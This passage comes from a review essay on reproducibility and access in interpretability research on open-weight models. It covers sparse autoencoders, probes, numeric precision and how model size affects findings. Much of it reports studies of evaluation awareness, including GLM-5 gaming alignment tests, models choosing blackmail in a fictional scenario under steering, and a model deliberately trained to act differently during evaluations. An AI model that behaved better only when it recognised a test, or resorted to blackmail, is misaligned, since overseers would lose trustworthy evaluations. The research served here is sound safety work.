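Sharing a random seed can also make dictionaries look more alike than they should. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, so a study that matches features across Gemma 2's layers might find agreement that comes partly from the shared starting weights. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at selected layers, so researchers can now check for this effect. He et al. avoided the problem in their study of Pythia's unembedding by fitting one dictionary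 to all the checkpoints at once.

The result most undermines plans to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. If one training run misses many interpretable features, failing to find a deception feature is weak evidence that the model can't deceive. The result matters less for work that finds a feature and shows by intervention that it affects the output. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

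### Comparison with simpler methods

A linear probe trained on labelled examples to detect toxic text can use any direction in a model's full activations. Training the probe on a sparse autoencoder's features instead limits it to the information the autoencoder kept, so with enough labels, the probe on full activations should be hard to outperform.

*ProbeSAE*, a set of dictionaries published on Hugging Face, includes a small comparison using AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Its "base" column appears to be an ordinary dictionary and its "dense" column a probe on the full activations. The ordinary dictionary did worse than the probe in three of five comparisons, with the largest gap on sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B (0.712 against 0.888). In the other two, both on toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, it was ahead by less than 0.01.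 These are one developer's figures for two tasks, so they give examples of dictionaries doing worse than probes but don't establish how common that is.

One option is to train the dictionary for a particular task, as ProbeSAE does. Its dictionaries beat the full activations in four of the five comparisons, though two of those margins were 0.004 or less. But this approach gives up much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, which is that researchers don't have to specify in advance what to look for.

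Another reply is that these are the wrong tests. Peng, Movva and colleagues titled a 2025 paper "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts" (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). A researcher who can already label toxic text can train a probe for it. A dictionary is more useful to someone who doesn't know why a model is behaving strangely, because it can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label. I find this largely convincing, but it makes seed dependence more important, since a single dictionary may not contain the relevant concept.

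Google DeepMind has shifted in the same direction, writing in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders, even as it releases its largest set. McDougall and colleagues say they are now less interested in new designs for sparse autoencoders and more interested in using them to trace large circuits and debug strange model behaviour. They also ask other researchers to find practical tasks on which these tools can compete with simple baselines.

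## What became reproducible, who could take part, and what stayed out of reach

The main arguments for releasing open models and tools have been that others can check published results, people outside a few companies can do the research, and their findings will apply to the strongest models. There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether results repeat, but much less on the other two points.

### Results that researchers have tried to repeat

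Anyone can download the exact weights that Wang and colleagues used for the name task, so rerunning an experiment on the same model is easy. Most published checks are more demanding and test a method or finding on another model.

A recent example concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Safety evaluations become unreliable if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to behave differently during evaluations so that they could study the problem. In the first of two training steps, they continued its pretraining on documents saying that it writes Python type hints during evaluations but not in ordinary use. After training, adding a steering vector to the model's activations made it act as if it were deployed.

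Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, rebuilt the Hua team's probe on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The probe comes from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". If $a(x)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $x$ in some layer, the probe's direction and score are

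$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\big), \qquad s(x) = a(x)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A high score means that the prompt resembles ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues tested whether the score separates real chat messages from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. Every model had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7, so the probe carried over moderately well, but reporting the best of several dozen layers overstates its performance. At some layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means the probe tended to score MASK prompts higher than real chat messages. The score also failed to predict which answers would mention a test. Its rank correlation with a judge model's ratings never reached 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than random directions achieved.

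The other example began with Anthropic steering its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 to suppress evaluation awareness and checking whether it then misbehaved more. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute repeated the approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, using a fictional scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary labelled as AI-generated, reports that steering changed how often GLM-5 chose blackmail, but so did control vectors unrelated to evaluation. One control vector, made from a pair of sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf, had about as large an effect. Steering towards "bottom" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top" led the model to output that it was in an evaluation and to refrain.

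The summary's details need some caution. If they are right, an unrelated vector is not a neutral baseline, and an evaluation vector having a larger effect than a control doesn't show that it works as intended. The institute's team still thought Anthropic had probably found real behaviour, but nobody outside Anthropic can settle the matter on Claude itself.

The table sets these two cases beside earlier ones.

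| Original finding | Repeated on | What held | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form early in training (Anthropic's private models) | Pythia | Rough timing | Too few checkpoints to watch them form |
| Circuit for the name task (GPT-2 small) | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | The main steps of the method | Copy suppression heads help the answer in Pythia, while they hurt it in GPT-2 |
| Causal tracing shows where to edit a fact (GPT-2 XL) | GPT-J | The edits work | Tracing does not predict the best layer |
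| Sparse autoencoders find a model's features | Pythia 160M, with a second seed | 42% of the features | The other 58% |
| Probe for evaluation awareness | Six models, 7B to 49B | It separates test prompts from chat | It does not predict what the model says |
| Steering against evaluation awareness (Claude) | GLM-5 | Steering changes behaviour | Unrelated vectors change it as much |

In several rows, reruns reproduced the measurement but did not support the original explanation for it. The list probably makes interpretability look less reliable than it is, because researchers seldom publish reruns that only confirm a result.

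### Why careful reruns can disagree

Two researchers who run the same prompts on the same weights can still get different numbers, and rounding is an easy cause to miss. Researchers usually run large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, its values are 0.125 apart. If the exact logits for "Mary" and "John" are 20.05 and 19.95, both round to 20, and the names appear equally likely when "Mary" should be about 10% more likely. In float16, the other common 16-bit format, values in that range are eight times closer together.

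These errors mostly cancel over thousands of prompts, so they have little effect on a result like GPT-2 small's average gap of 3.56 on the name task. They matter more for small effects, for tests that count exact matches, and for long answers, where one changed token near the start can change everything after it. The largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which are especially sensitive to rounding. For these, TransformerLens suggests either using a more precise number format or skipping its weight processing.

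Weight processing can also make steering experiments hard to compare. Heidari and colleagues scale each steering vector to the typical length of the activations at its layer, then multiply it by a strength between −1 and 1. If removing the mean shortens a typical stream vector from 5.5 to 3.7, as in the earlier four-number example, a strength of 0.5 adds a vector of length 2.7 without the removal and 1.9 with it. Two papers on GPT-2 could therefore both report a strength of 0.5 but add vectors of different lengths.

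The start-of-text token causes a similar problem because many models produce a far longer vector at the first position than anywhere else. In a 20-token prompt, a first-position vector of length 2,000 would alone add a vector of length 100 to the average over tokens. Including or excluding the first position can therefore affect the average more than anything in the prompt does.

The end of the prompt also matters, because chat models wrap each message in extra markers and a probe that reads the last token reads one of those. In Nemotron, the 49B model in the study by Heidari and colleagues, the last-token probe reached an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and stayed near chance after them. When they averaged the score over all tokens, the middle layers also separated the prompts. The choice of readout therefore affects the conclusion about where, or whether, the middle of the model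 represents evaluation.

Rerunning an experiment with more seeds helps only if the seeds vary the source of uncertainty in question. The ten seeds in the same study redraw the test prompts, so the error bars reflect uncertainty from the choice of prompts. They don't cover how the results might change if Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B again, because there is only one Qwen3-8B. In the PolyPythias runs, two of ten 410M models went wrong in training, which suggests that this uncertainty can be large, but no outsider can afford to measure it at the size of GLM-5.

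Comparing logits with the native implementation on one published prompt, in 32-bit precision, would catch most of the avoidable causes within minutes, but it would not catch weight processing.

### Which models interpretability papers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure how far interpretability research lags behind the best models. They took 184 papers from a 2024 survey of the field, recorded the largest open-weight model each one studied, and looked up that model's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects. For models with no published score, they filled in a value from similar models.

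Few papers studied a model that scored 70% or more. Even among papers published since February 2023, when stronger open models became available, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, and many of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues infer that engineering and infrastructure are part of the problem, along with a shortage of capable models.

The 60.6% figure comes from the makers of NNsight and NDIF, who were presenting their tools as the remedy. There are other reasons to discount it a little. The papers come from one survey's reading list, which may favour detailed circuit work, and researchers do that work on small models because it is easier there. A paper published in spring 2023 probably began before the better models appeared. The count also doesn't separate researchers who had no better option from those who chose GPT-2 small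 because a question about induction heads doesn't need a better model. Even so, the true share is probably not small, but the count predates open models with a trillion parameters.

Much recent work still uses small models. A 2026 study of the unembedding by He and colleagues used Pythia models up to 6.9B, and others that year were still analysing sparse autoencoders for the 70M model. Once a model has a circuit analysis, published dictionaries and working example code, the next researcher saves weeks by choosing it too. This makes results comparable, but it also means that the field's general picture is based on the quirks of a few models. For example, a researcher who knew only GPT-2 would have thought it normal for the copy suppression heads in the table to harm performance on the name task.

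ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, publishes exercises in which students use TransformerLens to look for induction heads and rebuild the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Many people have therefore repeated those two results, but any mistake in the library would affect the results of all students who follow the same instructions with it.

Good counts of participants are hard to find. The supporter's count of 500 repositories that rely on TransformerLens doesn't measure how many people finished a project, and coursework would inflate it.

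### What it costs to study larger models

Studying a mid-sized model now costs a modest amount. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained its probes on Llama 3.3 70B with an H200 GPU rented from the marketplace Vast.ai. All the experiments took about 40 GPU hours, which would cost $120 at a plausible rental price of $3 an hour. The code and data are public, so a student could repeat the study for about that much.

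Computing power still limits experiments that need many long generations. Heidari and colleagues at Mila, a large academic AI institute in Quebec, completed 3,380 steering runs on H100 GPUs, but left Gemma 4 31B and the 49B Nemotron out of the steering experiments for lack of computing power. Above that size, the work has mostly moved to institutions with clusters. vLLM-Lens used 20 H100s to run its probes on GLM 5, and a government institute carried out the blackmail replication. NDIF is meant to give researchers without clusters access to large models, but the models it listed in April 2026 were older.

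Outside researchers can now take part in ways they couldn't when GPT-3 appeared, and a university group can study a 70B model. The experiments most relevant to the strongest models are still limited to a handful of well-funded teams.

### Whether small-model findings carry over

Some kinds of findings carry over to other models better than others. Methods such as ROME and the logit lens have carried over best, although both needed some rework. Mechanisms for easy tasks, such as the name task, have also carried over fairly well.

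Other findings change with model size, such as the effect of number frequency on arithmetic and the importance of single attention heads for ambiguous words. All these comparisons use models with well under 100 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about models a hundred times larger.

The strongest evidence that small models are not enough for some interpretability research came in 2026, when Read and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gamed alignment tests, and that Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, was aware of being evaluated. They did not find the same in smaller models. Researchers cannot study the mechanism behind a behaviour in a model that does not show it.

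A model can recognise a test without gaming it. In the institute's blackmail scenario, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in roughly 25% of runs, and it resorted to blackmail about as often in those runs as in the others. In another scenario, involving an email about funding, it mentioned a test in only about 7% of runs. GLM-5 is more worrying because its behaviour appeared to depend on recognising the test.

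Heidari and colleagues used probes to find that models of 7 and 8 billion parameters represent the difference between a test and a chat, which complicates the claim that smaller models lack evaluation awareness. The Olmo 3 base models do so before any fine-tuning. However, smaller models rarely mention this difference in their answers. The researchers sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate each answer from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy). They then steered four of the models towards the evaluation side and recorded the largest rise in the average rating.

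| Model | Answers rated above 0 | Answers rated 2 or 3 | Largest rise from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.2% | 0.20% | About 0.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.4% | 0.17% | About 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 0.10% | Not tested |
| Olmo 3 32B | 6.1% | 0.13% | About 0.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.3% | 0.10% | Irregular, with many empty answers |
| Nemotron 49B | 0.2% | 0.07% | Not tested |

Almost all ratings above zero were "weak or ambiguous". Clear awareness appeared in at most 6 answers out of 3,000, and neither column of ratings rises steadily with size. The 0.2% here is far below the 25% for Kimi K2.5, but the two figures come from different prompts. Heidari and colleagues also told their judge to choose the lower rating when in doubt, and they cut each answer off at 1,024 tokens, so any remark later in a long chain of reasoning went unrated.

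The same steering recipe had the largest effect on the two smallest models, hardly affected Olmo 3 32B and produced blank answers in Qwen3 32B, which is a reason for caution about the method. Heidari and colleagues measured each effect against the unsteered model, so the doubts about GLM-5 raised by the shelf vectors also apply here.

### Size is not the only difference

Besides having more parameters, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 are recent, come from different developers than the smaller models, and went through different fine-tuning. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rises with size across open-weight families, but training matters as well. In Olmo 3 32B, the share of answers rated above 0 was 0.9% for the base model, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% for the finished reasoning model, all at the same size.

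In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Bharadwaj discusses work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute showing that newer open-weight models mention evaluation more often, which makes them look safer in tests than they otherwise would. The post compares the 3 and 3.1 releases of Olmo's 32B reasoning model, which share a base model and use the same data at every stage, so neither size nor data can explain a difference between them.

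The Singapore lab Neo Research ran a version of Anthropic's misalignment test on Chinese models and gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness and GLM 5.1 a score of 39%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) describes a rise from near zero in a few months. That is fast for an effect of model size alone, but fine-tuning may not explain all of it. Nobody has trained matched models at this scale, and the observations fit either cause or both.

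If a smaller model lacks a behaviour, researchers can train it in, as Hua and colleagues did. Because they know exactly what they trained in, they can easily tell whether a method finds it. It is unknown whether a behaviour installed by a few documents works inside the model like one that arose by itself, and checking would require a model in which it did arise. This is partly why some researchers now start with the large models. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which investigates the causes of odd behaviour in language models, studies only frontier open models because they allow more kinds of evidence than a closed model's API.

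### How close open models are, and what they leave out

If findings from small models do not carry over to larger ones, the gap between the best open-weight models and the closed ones matters. *GLM-5* (2026), the developers' own report, claims the best results among open models and a narrower gap to Claude Opus 4.5. Independent tests put the gap at months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025.

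The UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed frontier models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated network attacks and is based on fewer scenarios. By comparison, outsiders waited about two years after GPT-3 for freely downloadable weights of a similar size.

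A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites an estimate by the US standards institute NIST that GLM-5.3, released in August, was about four months behind on cyber tasks. The article also reports that, in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, non-identical assessment. These results concern hacking, and a model that is four months behind on that could be further behind on other tasks.

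The developers of GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro released trained weights but not the pretraining data or a series of checkpoints from pretraining, and these omissions limit interpretability more than the lag does. A researcher can probe GLM-5 for evaluation awareness and steer it, but can't find out whether the behaviour came from web pages about AI safety tests, answers written by another model or reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues could trace the word "wait" to one stage of Olmo 3's training because Ai2 publishes a model after every stage, but outsiders can't do the same study on GLM-5.

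The largest fully open models have 70 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GLM-5, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion. Size might not matter if smaller models showed evaluation awareness, but Olmo 3 32B, whose training history is public, showed clear signs of it in only 4 of 3,000 answers. Researchers could look for scenarios that provoke it more often, or use Ai2's published data to train a version of the model that shows it more. Otherwise, they would need a developer of a very large model to publish its checkpoints.
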